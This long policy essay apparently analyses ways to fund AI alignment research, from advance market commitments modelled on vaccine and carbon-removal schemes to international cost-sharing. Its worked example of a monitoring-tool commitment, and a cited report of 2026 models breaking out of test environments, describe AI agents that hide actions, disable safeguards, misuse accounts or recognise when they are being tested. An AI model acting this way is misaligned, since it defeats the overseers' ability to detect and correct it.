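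They also compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison probably overstates the commitment's effect, because early worries about safety and a change in funding priorities may have slowed the rotavirus vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends more robustness checks on the paper's estimates.

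The commitment probably got more doses to children sooner. But the donors had first considered a malaria vaccine, which would have needed much more research, and chose pneumococcus partly because they expected quick results. The best-known advance market commitment is therefore weak evidence on whether such a promise can produce something that does not yet exist.

### Getting a factory built

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why a nearly finished product may still need a commitment. Once a company has built a factory, it cannot get the money back, so a buyer can bargain the price down towards the cost of making each dose. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none.

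Suppose a dose costs $3 to make, plus $1 for its share of the factory, and is worth $4.50 to a donor. It is worth making, since the total cost is $4. But once the factory exists, the two sides bargain over the $1.50 between $3 and $4.50. If they split it equally, the company gets 75 cents, which does not cover the $1 it spent on the factory. It will build only if

value of a dose ≥ c + κ/β

where c is the cost of making a dose, κ is its share of the factory and β is the share of the gains that the company wins in bargaining. Here the dose would have to be worth $3 + $1/0.5 = $5.

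A promised top-up can solve this problem, but not if a single company can collect the whole fund however little it produces. That company can build a small factory and collect the money slowly. The pneumococcal scheme avoided this by tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. A company earned $7.50 in top-ups for each extra dose of yearly supply ($1.5 billion divided by 200 million). In a simulation by Snyder and colleagues, a single manufacturer supplied 200 million doses a year under this rule and only 55 million without it.

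### Getting research done

With a distant product, the company must pay for research before it builds anything, and the buyer has even more to gain from breaking its promise afterwards. The donor therefore has to lock the money in an account that it cannot use for anything else. In Kremer and colleagues' model, the company does the research if the fund F is large enough that

F ≥ (R − π)/β

where R is the cost of the research and π is the profit the company would expect from ordinary bargaining without a fund. If the research costs $100 million, π is $40 million and β is one half, the fund has to be at least $120 million. That is twice the $60 million gap, because the company can unlock the money only by making a deal with the donor, who uses this to bargain for a lower price.

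A worse problem is that a company might skip the research and make something useless that still qualifies, because nobody can write a perfect specification years in advance. If the donor refused to buy it, the money would stay locked up, so both sides would do better by approving the useless product and splitting the $120 million. The company would get $60 million for almost no work, whereas a real vaccine would earn it nothing ($40 million + $60 million − $100 million).

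The solution is to make the user pay something too. A country that has to contribute even a few cents will not buy a useless vaccine, so the company earns nothing from making one. Kremer and colleagues call this payment a "kill switch". It works only if the user can tell that the product is useless.

### Operation Warp Speed

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American government bought vaccines in advance through Operation Warp Speed, but it also paid for some of the research. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, with an option to buy up to 500 million more, according to *COVID-19 Outbreak Management and Vaccination Strategy in The United States of America*. The payment depended on regulators authorising the vaccine. Moncef Slaoui, who led the operation, said in an interview that Pfizer wanted no money upfront, only an assured market if its vaccine worked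 (Michigan Public, 2021).

Moderna got both kinds of support. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists $955 million for developing its vaccine and $3.1 billion for 200 million doses. Together, these come to about $20 a dose, almost the same as the $19.50 the government agreed to pay Pfizer. But if the vaccines had failed, Pfizer would have borne its own losses, while the government would have lost what it had spent on Moderna's development.

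Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, so the two contracts are poor evidence that either method was faster. High demand for a Covid vaccine also gave companies a strong reason to hurry, and both vaccines drew on decades of publicly funded science. The contracts do show why a funder might want to offer both methods. Pfizer could afford to wait for its money, while Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed funding earlier, as an alignment nonprofit usually would.

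The government also avoided relying on a single approach by choosing vaccines that produced an immune response in different ways, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A funder of AI tools could similarly reserve part of its fund for suppliers with different methods, which would reduce the duplication that prizes tend to cause.

### Paying for carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that includes Stripe, Google and now Anthropic, makes a similar promise to buy carbon removal, in which suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. It started in 2022 with a plan to spend about $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026, Frontier announced another $915 million, for a total of $1.8 billion (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

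By October 2026, suppliers had delivered 91,837 of the 1,835,427 tons that Frontier had contracted, or 5%, according to Frontier's *Progress*. The contracts are worth $679 million, or about $370 a ton. Many deliveries are not due for years, so the low percentage does not mean the suppliers have failed. Under one deal listed in Frontier's *Writing*, for example, a supplier will remove 20,932 tons between 2028 and 2031 for $11.7 million. But Frontier warns that some deliveries may never happen.

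Like Warp Speed, Frontier combines upfront payments with purchase commitments. It pays young companies $250,000 to $1.5 million upfront and promises more mature ones $10 million to $50 million on delivery.

Frontier has helped create a market for carbon removal. About a dozen companies worked on it in 2022, and now hundreds do. More than 350 other corporate buyers have bought almost four million tons of removal. Some of this would surely have happened without Frontier, though it signed the first commercial deals for several methods.

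Voluntary buyers can't keep the market growing forever. Frontier now requires every new deal to have a clear path to lasting demand through government policy. It argues that governments take years to make policy and prefer proven technologies, so early buyers have to keep suppliers in business until policy creates that demand.

### What an alignment commitment could buy

A reader of *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentioned a group that was considering a commitment for "AI safety credits", apparently similar to carbon credits. The credits would need a unit, but alignment research has no equivalent of a ton of carbon dioxide. Two studies of deception may differ in value by a factor of a thousand. A theorem or an insight has no quantity to buy, because anyone can copy it for free once it is published, so a funder who wants one should offer a grant or a prize.

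Some products that would help to keep AI systems under control do come in units:

| Product | Unit | Possible specification | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | One model examined | What auditors must test, what access they need and what they must publish | Experienced auditors are scarce |
| Monitoring software | 1,000 AI agents watched for a year | The share of planted sabotage it catches, and how many false alarms it raises | Users cannot see what it misses |
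| Interpretability tools | One model analysed | The share of planted flaws it finds | Flaws that arise in training may look different |
| Secure compute | One hour on a protected chip | Hired attackers fail to steal the model | It does more to stop thieves than to align models |

Audits are the most like vaccine factories, because an audit firm has to train staff before it has clients. A promise of future sales would make hiring them less risky. The donor should add the same amount to the payment for every completed audit, whatever the auditor concludes.

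Software needs no factory, because extra copies cost almost nothing. A commitment would instead help developers recover the cost of development, and the price cap would keep a sole supplier from overcharging. But a funder could also pay for development directly and give the software away, as Anthropic did with Petri. A commitment makes more sense when customers need continuing service, such as updates for new models, or when the funder does not know who could build the product.

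### An example: a monitoring tool

An advance market commitment could, for example, promise purchases of a tool that monitors AI agents and warns their owner when one hides what it has done, switches off a safeguard or uses an account it was told to leave alone. To qualify, the tool would have to catch 90% of the sabotage that testers plant, raise no more than one false alarm per 10,000 actions, and work on agents from at least three developers. The UK's AI Security Institute would run the tests and keep them secret. The buyers would be banks, hospitals, software companies and anyone else who uses a lot of agents.

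A licence covers 1,000 agents for a year and costs the supplier $10,000 in compute and support. The supplier may charge customers no more than $12,000. Donors put $60 million in a locked account and aim for 2,000 licences a year for five years. A supplier that promises 1,000 a year, half the target, can earn up to half the fund, or $30 million. It receives this as an extra $20,000 on each of its first 1,500 licences.

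If the supplier sells everything it promised, it makes $22,000 on each of the first 1,500 licences and $2,000 on each of the other 3,500, for a total of $40 million. Suppose the tool costs $10 million to develop and has a one-in-three chance of passing the tests. Leaving out interest, the expected profit from trying is

(1/3 × $40 million) − $10 million = $3.3 million

This depends on how many customers want the tool:

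| Licences sold per year | Profit if the tool passes, before development costs | Expected profit from trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 million | $3.3 million |
| 500 | $35 million | $1.7 million |
| 273 | $30 million | $0 |
| 100 | $11 million | −$6.3 million |

If demand halves, the supplier loses little, because it still collects the whole top-up, only more slowly. But a supplier that expects to sell fewer than about 270 licences a year should not start.

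If two suppliers try independently and sales go well, the donors would pay $20 million on average for a 56% chance of getting at least one working tool. Grants of $10 million to each of the same two teams would cost the same and give the same chance. With a purchase commitment, as with a prize, the donors pay nothing if both teams fail and don't have to choose the teams, but they exclude any team that can't raise $10 million. A Moderna-style contract with $3 million upfront and a smaller top-up would let more of those teams take part.

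### Specifications that go out of date

A pneumococcal vaccine that qualified in 2010 was still useful in 2020, but a monitoring tool that catches misbehavior in this year's AI agents may miss it in next year's. A contract that kept paying for the tool after that would waste money.

The donors could require a new test every six months, using the latest models. The top-up in the example takes 18 months to pay out at full sales, or $10 million every half-year. If the tool has an 80% chance of passing each new test and loses the rest of the top-up when it fails, the supplier should expect

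$10 million + $8 million + $6.4 million = $24.4 million

instead of $30 million. The donors would have to raise the top-up by about 23% to give it the same incentive.

Changing the tests also brings back the hold-up problem, because donors who regret their promise could make the next test impossible to pass. The contract should therefore fix how tests are chosen. For example, it could require each test to use the same kinds of sabotage with the newest model from each of three named developers. The supplier would still bear the risk that those models become much harder to monitor. It can't predict this any better than the donors can, so it would want a higher price.

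A price cap for software has to cover maintenance as well as the cost of serving one more customer, because the supplier has to keep paying for updates after the top-up ends. At 1,000 licences a year, the $2,000 margin gives the supplier $2 million a year to spend on updates. If keeping up with new models cost $5 million a year, the supplier would lose $3 million a year and look for a way out of the contract.

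### Tools that pass the test and fail in use

The kill switch may not work for monitoring tools. A health ministry can find out whether a vaccine prevents disease, but a bank whose monitoring tool raises no alarms cannot easily tell whether its agents are behaving well or the tool is missing misbehavior. The bank might even prefer a tool that misses misbehavior, because it would have fewer alarms to investigate. Its $12,000 payment therefore shows that the tool is convenient, but not that it works.

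Testers could plant sabotage in customers' real systems, with the customers' permission, and withhold half of the top-up until they saw how much of the sabotage the tool caught. The donors could also pay outsiders who demonstrated an attack that the tool missed. These measures would expose a tool that worked only in the laboratory. They would be less effective against an agent that recognises planted sabotage and can tell when nobody is testing it.

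This also weakens the defence of generous prices. Overpaying for vaccines was a small mistake because doctors knew the vaccines saved lives cheaply. If donors overpay for a monitoring tool that does not work, they lose the money, and the tool's users may trust their AI agents more than they should.

### Demand without a rule

The donors in the vaccine scheme paid most of the price of each dose, so a poor country had to pay only a few cents. The companies in the monitoring example would have to pay $12,000 for each licence to prevent harm that may fall mostly on other people, so many would not buy one. The largest AI companies might not buy either, because they already build monitoring for their own models.

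A guarantee to buy some licences would reassure suppliers. In Snyder and colleagues' vaccine model, a 50% chance that nobody would want the doses stopped a manufacturer from making any, and UNICEF's modest guarantees solved the problem. Guarantees of the same size would be too small here. Over three years they would cover 450 licences, worth $9.9 million to the supplier, which needs $30 million to justify trying. If the donors guaranteed the full $30 million, the supplier could earn it without any willing customers, so the commitment would become a prize.

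Snyder and colleagues suggest that whoever has the most control over a risk should bear it. For monitoring, that is the government, because it could require companies that use agents in banking or health care to monitor them with an approved tool. But a legislature will hesitate to require a tool that suppliers have not built, and suppliers will hesitate to build it until companies have to buy it. A commitment could break this deadlock by having donors pay for the early sales. The rule would take effect once, say, two tools had passed the tests.

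Audits may need less help with demand. The White House accord commits six companies to outside audits, but it is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes Amodei's call for independent evaluators inside frontier companies. If a law required either of these, companies would have to pay for the work. Donors would then waste money by subsidizing every audit, but they could still help new audit firms hire staff before the law took effect.

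### The 2026 proposals

A 2026 proposal would have donors cover part of the price of safety products that AI companies use. It suggests outside audits, secure computing clusters and tools that make interpretability work on large models. Its main argument is that gifts from newly rich AI employees will soon overwhelm the few people who can assess grants. Needing fewer grant assessors is a real advantage, but somebody would still have to write the specification and run the tests, and few people can do that well either. The proposal does not specify an amount of money.

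Critics of similar ideas object that a commitment must be very large to attract companies to risky research. Supporters reply that this matters less now that donors have so much to give. They also suggest paying for smaller milestones, which would help suppliers that cannot wait years for their first payment.

Another critic points out that Western drug companies already have huge markets, yet their research is cautious and inefficient. On this view, advance market commitments work best for products that are technically easy but commercially unattractive. The pneumococcal scheme fits this description well.

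Routine audits are probably the AI product best suited to an advance market commitment, because evaluators already know how to do some of them. Donors who want to try a small commitment could start with a top-up of $200,000 on each of the first 100 audits, which would cost $20 million. If the same few evaluators simply charged more, the donors would find out within a year or two and could stop after those 100.

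Lobbying could spoil even a small commitment. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a nearly finished product have the most reason to lobby over the specification, to include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. For example, an AI company that already sells monitoring software would want a specification that only its software meets. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money, so that no group is assured of funding while it writes the specification.

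## Sharing the cost among countries

A government that counts only the benefit to its own people will turn down some alignment research whose worldwide benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose Americans get a quarter of the worldwide benefit. A project that costs $100 million and is worth $1 billion to the world is worth $250 million to them, so their government would gain even if it paid the full cost. If the project is worth only $300 million to the world, Americans get $75 million, and their government will refuse unless other countries contribute, though each of those would prefer that someone else pay.

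### What one country would pay for alone

Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into five kinds by how much cooperation they need, and AI Impacts (2016) describes them in a post about friendly AI. Some goods need only one country's best effort. Asteroid defence is the usual example, and the post puts knowledge in the same group. Others, such as nuclear non-proliferation, depend on countries not doing something they want to do. An agreement not to train dangerous models would also depend on such restraint, and would be much harder to arrange than paying for research.

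An essay in Resources, written after the 2007 climate talks in Bali, describes a hypothetical asteroid that would hit the Earth in 25 years. A single country would pay to deflect it, because the impact would cause extinction. The essay calls climate change the hardest case. Neither the United States nor China then produced more than a quarter of emissions, so even the two together could not have solved the problem.

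AI is much more concentrated, with nearly all the most capable models coming from companies in those two countries. Alignment research also costs little relative to the size of their economies. The $2 billion that donors and governments may spend on AI safety in 2026 is less than a hundredth of a percent of American GDP, so the United States could easily pay for all of it.

But the American testing centre gets only $10 million a year, although the United States hosts most of the companies and would suffer badly from a disaster at one of them. Governments would more readily pay to deflect the asteroid, because everyone could see it coming and engineers have several ideas for moving it. Politicians disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nobody can promise them that a given sum will fix it. So national funding probably leaves a smaller gap for alignment research than for climate, but a country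 with enough at stake to close that gap may still not do so.

### A bill set by national income

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, charges its 25 member states according to their national income, so it doesn't need to hold pledging conferences. The members will pay 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026, or roughly $1.5 billion. Germany's share is 20.4% (252 million francs), Britain's is 15.1% and France's is 13.0%. Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2 million francs.

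Here is how a $1 billion alignment laboratory might divide its bill by GDP, using round figures for the size of each economy:

| Member | GDP | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $30 trillion | $375 million |
| European Union | $21 trillion | $263 million |
| China | $19 trillion | $238 million |
| Japan | $4 trillion | $50 million |
| United Kingdom | $4 trillion | $50 million |
| Canada | $2 trillion | $25 million |

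Britain would pay less than it already spends on its own institute, while the United States would pay more than 37 times its centre's budget. Congress would probably resist the proposal for that reason.

Income measures ability to pay, but one could argue that countries should pay according to the danger they create. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the AI supercomputing capacity it could track, and China about 15%. If contributions were proportional to that capacity, the United States would owe about $750 million. Income is the safer choice because members are more likely to accept it, and a formula only works if they do.

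Members also want contracts or jobs in return for their contributions. CERN calculates a "return coefficient" for each member, which is its share of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 6% of the contracts scores 0.6, and CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes any member below 1 as "poorly balanced". An alignment laboratory would mostly buy researchers' time and cloud computing, and American companies would probably get much of the computing money. If other members demanded a fair share of the jobs instead, the laboratory would have to hire partly by nationality in a field that is already short of experienced people.

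The countries that pay the most would also want control. For one vote in June 2026, the cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) specifies that a proposal needs the support of a majority of the members voting, and of members who pay at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so the other 22 members could narrowly outvote them if they all agreed, but not if Slovakia sided with the three. Under the same rule, neither the United States nor China could block a decision of the $1 billion laboratory alone, but together they could block any decision.

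### What voluntary pledges raised

In July 2021, the G20 High Level Independent Panel (2021) asked governments for at least $15 billion a year in extra international money for pandemic preparedness, over five years. This would at least double existing spending, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High Level Independent Panel Releases Report on Financing the Global Commons*. The Center for Global Development's *World Leaders* (2021) explains that a new fund was to provide at least $10 billion of it each year.

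The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Each donor decides how much to give.

| Date | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The G20 panel proposed a fund | At least $10 billion a year |
| Late 2022 | The Pandemic Fund launched | $1.4 billion in pledges |
| October 2024 | Donors made new pledges | $982 million towards a $2 billion target |
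| June 2026 | Total pledged so far | Nearly $3 billion |

The launch figure comes from Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges* and the 2024 figure from Ravelo (2024). In its first three and a half years, the fund attracted about as much as the panel wanted it to receive every four months. Other organisations also pay for preparedness, so total funding worldwide was larger. But the fund could have used more money, since applicants asked for more than six times what it had available, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026).

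The fund points out that recipient countries and development banks added $10.1 billion to its $1.4 billion in grants. Some of that $10.1 billion would surely have gone to hospitals and laboratories anyway.

Even the money pledged is not all guaranteed. Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024) reported an American pledge of $667 million, two thirds of the total pledged in the 2024 round. KFF, a health research group, notes that such pledges become money only when Congress approves them.

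### Panic and neglect

The Pandemic Fund (2026) says it aims to break "the cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and lose interest before the next one. The fund has not yet broken that cycle. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) cites a projection that health aid will be more than 25% lower in 2030 than in 2024. The United States, until recently one of the largest donors to the vaccine partnership Gavi, gave it nothing in 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker*.

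In May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over a new Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa, and within two weeks the fund's board had made up to $220.6 million available for it, as the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) records. But there was no vaccine to buy for this type of Ebola, the Bundibugyo virus, even though scientists had known about it since 2007. By 13 September the outbreak had killed more than 3,500 people, and there was still no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

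CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, pays for vaccine research before outbreaks, which makes it the closest of these bodies to a funder of alignment research. It also depends on pledges. CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its 2027 to 2031 plan and had secured $1.1 billion when the plan launched. In September, while the outbreak was in the news, Norway promised $106 million and Britain up to £100 million, or $134 million (CEPI (2026)). Together these pledges cover less than a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion. Britain had pledged £160 million in 2022, when Covid was more recent.

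Governments may be in their first panic about AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that in 2026 broke out of their test environments or acted outside what the tests allowed. If politicians treat AI as they treated pandemics, their interest will fade after a quiet year or two, and a five-year research programme will lose its funding halfway through. Anyone who wants steady funding should try to get governments to make binding commitments while they are still worried.

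### Borrowing against future payments

Eleven governments have signed legally binding pledges to pay the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) about $9.7 billion in instalments until 2037 (IFFIm (2026)). IFFIm sells bonds to investors, passes the cash to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and repays the investors as the instalments arrive. Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026) describes a $1 billion bond sold in April 2026 at 4% interest, only 0.16 percentage points more than the American government was paying.

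Bond sales have raised $11.3 billion since 2006, but only $6.6 billion has reached Gavi's programmes. Much of the rest repaid earlier bonds, paid interest or went into a reserve that must cover a year of debt payments. About 5% of the $6.6 billion went to CEPI. In 2020, Norway promised ten yearly instalments starting in 2021, and IFFIm planned to borrow against them to raise 2 billion kroner immediately for work that included a Covid vaccine (IFFIm).

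This suits research with a deadline. Suppose governments promise $100 million at the start of each year from 2027 to 2036. At 4% interest, a facility could borrow against all ten payments and have

$100 million × (1 + 1/1.04 + 1/1.04² + … + 1/1.04⁹) = $844 million

at the start of 2027. Use the same made-up dates as before, with the handover of AI research to AI equally likely in the middle of each year from 2028 to 2032, and suppose each year's research is finished by December:

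| Year | Chance that the research is in time | Spending as instalments arrive | Spending with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100% | $100 million | $281 million |
| 2028 | 80% | $100 million | $281 million |
| 2029 | 60% | $100 million | $281 million |
| 2030 | 40% | $100 million | $0 |
| 2031 | 20% | $100 million | $0 |
| 2032–2036 | 0% | $500 million | $0 |

On average, $300 million of research would be done in time without borrowing and $675 million with it. That increase is well worth the $156 million in interest, though the interest would be a loss if there were no deadline.

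The field would have to be able to spend an extra $281 million a year, and good reviewers are scarce. Taxpayers would still be paying in 2036 for research that may have become useless in 2029. A later government might resent that but could not easily cancel the payments, which makes the arrangement attractive to anyone worried that alignment research will be neglected.

Borrowing does nothing about free riding, because somebody still has to make the pledges. The United States is not one of IFFIm's eleven donors.

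### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A government that fears paying alone can promise to pay only if others do. Take three countries, A, B and C, and suppose every $1 million of research is worth $600,000 to each of them. A country's gain, in millions of dollars, is

0.6 × total spending − its own payment

A country that spends $1 million alone loses $400,000, so none of them will do it. If all three countries spend $100 million each, each gains $80 million (0.6 × 300 − 100). But once A and B have paid, C does better by staying out, because it gets $120 million of benefit without spending anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett (1999) notes that if countries play it only once, letting each decide separately defeats the common good.

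Conditions change what C can expect:

| What A and B promise | Each country's gain if C joins | A's and B's gains if C stays out | C's gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million whatever happens | $80 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| $100 million if C joins, otherwise nothing | $80 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million if C joins, otherwise $60 million | $80 million | $12 million | $72 million |

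The all-or-nothing promise gives C the strongest reason to join, but C may not believe it. If C refuses, A and B can still gain $20 million each by going ahead without C, so they will be tempted to break the promise. A promise to fall back to $60 million is easier to believe because A and B give up only $8 million each by keeping it. C still does better by joining under this promise.

Governments already use conditions like these. American law limits the country's contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to a third of the total, so other donors must give two dollars for every American dollar. This puts pressure on them to give more, but if they don't, the fund can end up with less money. In 2024 the United States pledged $667 million to the Pandemic Fund, a third of the fund's $2 billion target, while everyone else pledged about $315 million. If the United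 States had limited its pledge to a third of the actual total, it would have pledged about $158 million, and the fund would have raised less than half as much.

The countries also have to agree on what counts as paying. C could rename $100 million of its existing computer science grants "alignment research" and collect its gain without adding any money. The agreement should therefore count only money paid into a common account or spending above a fixed past level.

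### A CERN for alignment

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues discussed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN. It would bring leading researchers together and give them many engineers, a lot of compute and access to advanced models. They thought the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that companies might refuse to share their models.

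The comparison with CERN fails on access to models. CERN's members built an accelerator together because it was too expensive for a single European country, whereas the frontier models that alignment researchers need already exist and belong to private companies. A shared laboratory could train its own, but CERN's whole yearly budget would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. The laboratory would also become another competitor in the AI race.

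The companies' governments might not let them share their models, either. The White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models even from Britain, a close ally, so a laboratory with Chinese staff would be much less likely to get them.

Countries could share tests without sharing their secret models. Researchers at an international laboratory could develop a test on models that anyone can download, and each country's own institute could then run it on that country's secret models and report the result. The laboratory would get less detail and would have to trust the reports, but this would still be far better than studying only models that are months out of date.

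Speed is another worry. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. ITER, a fusion experiment in France, shows that the United States and China can share a research project. Both joined in 2006, along with Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Members mostly contribute parts, which brings orders to each member's factories but makes the parts hard to fit together. ITER originally planned to switch the machine on in 2016, and now expects to start research in 2034.

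An international fund would be quicker to set up than a laboratory, because it needs no building and can pay people where they already work. Fox proposes such a fund, with 11 countries contributing 1% of their public research budgets. If the contributions were voluntary, the fund might raise too little, as the Pandemic Fund did, so the 1% would have to be a treaty obligation. The fund would also need grantmakers, and governments would probably fight over whom to appoint.

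### What rivals could safely share

Alignment research has military uses. A general wants an AI system that reliably follows orders, and a method that stops a customer service agent from ignoring instructions may do the same for a drone. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Should Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They think research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. Applying their questions to other kinds of results suggests something like this:

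| Result | Danger in sharing it | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of how to oversee stronger models | Usually small | Everyone |
| Methods for testing honesty | Developers may train models to pass | Everyone, with the actual test questions kept secret |
| Ways to verify what a data centre is running | Inspectors may see other secrets | Rival governments, if they design the equipment together |
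| Training methods that also improve performance | Rivals get better models | Depends on how large the improvement is |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | The questions may contain useful instructions | A few cleared experts |

Some sharing between countries doesn't require governments. Blomquist and colleagues' paper on AI safety as a public good has co-authors at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Concordia AI in Beijing, as well as at Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. A fund for more joint papers on theory would be cheap and reveal little, and it would not give anyone more access to unreleased models.

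### The United States and China

The United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and held new talks in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Neither government's statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions joint research or money.

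The presidents still disagree in public about regulating AI. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A research fund might be easier to accept than rules because it wouldn't control anyone. But it would still need money from Congress, which since 2011 has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. When the two countries renewed their science agreement in 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

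China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July, has 29 member countries, but the big Western democracies have stayed out, Roytburg reports. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Countries that share this view will not pay for a Western laboratory, but they might join a fund that gave their researchers free tools and compute.

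Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund expects the talks to achieve little soon, because the two sides have different priorities, politics and business models, but thinks they could lay a foundation for more serious work. A joint laboratory looks out of reach for now, but a small joint project might be feasible. The incident channel will need common definitions of an incident and its severity, which researchers from both countries could write together without seeing each other's models. If that went well, a sensible next step would be to design equipment together for verifying what a data centre is running, since neither side would trust equipment the other had designed alone.

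### National programmes that work together

Governments could instead keep their own programmes and coordinate them. They already have the staff, contracts and security clearances, and no parliament has to ratify anything. A government can keep its most sensitive work at home and share the rest. If one country cuts its budget after an election, the others carry on. By contrast, the international laboratory in the example above would lose more than a third of its income if the United States stopped contributing.

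Separate programmes also try different ideas, which is useful while nobody knows which will work. Ten alignment teams in ten countries may well learn more than one team ten times the size, whereas CERN's members could not have got the same results by each building a smaller accelerator.

Funders in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have a method for joint projects. A team with members in several of these countries sends one proposal to one agency, which reviews it. The other agencies normally accept that agency's decision, and each pays the researchers in its own country. Alignment research needs to save reviewers' time, and this method would help. Three other governments could have funded all the Alignment Project's unsuccessful finalists by paying about £6 million each, with hardly any extra reviewing.

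However, if nobody has to pay, ten governments and the EU's AI Office cannot be relied on to fill a gap in alignment research just because they meet. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 without China, announced about $11 million for research at its first meeting, but the money was for dealing with AI-generated content rather than alignment. Each government still has a reason to choose work that helps its own companies and to leave dull but useful work, such as repeating other people's experiments, to others.

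A small common fund could pay for replications, free software and the upkeep of shared tests, while national programmes paid for the rest. If six governments each contributed $10 million a year, on condition that at least four others did the same, the fund would have $60 million a year. Each government could afford its share and commit it without a treaty. If one dropped out, the other five would still meet the condition, so the fund could continue.
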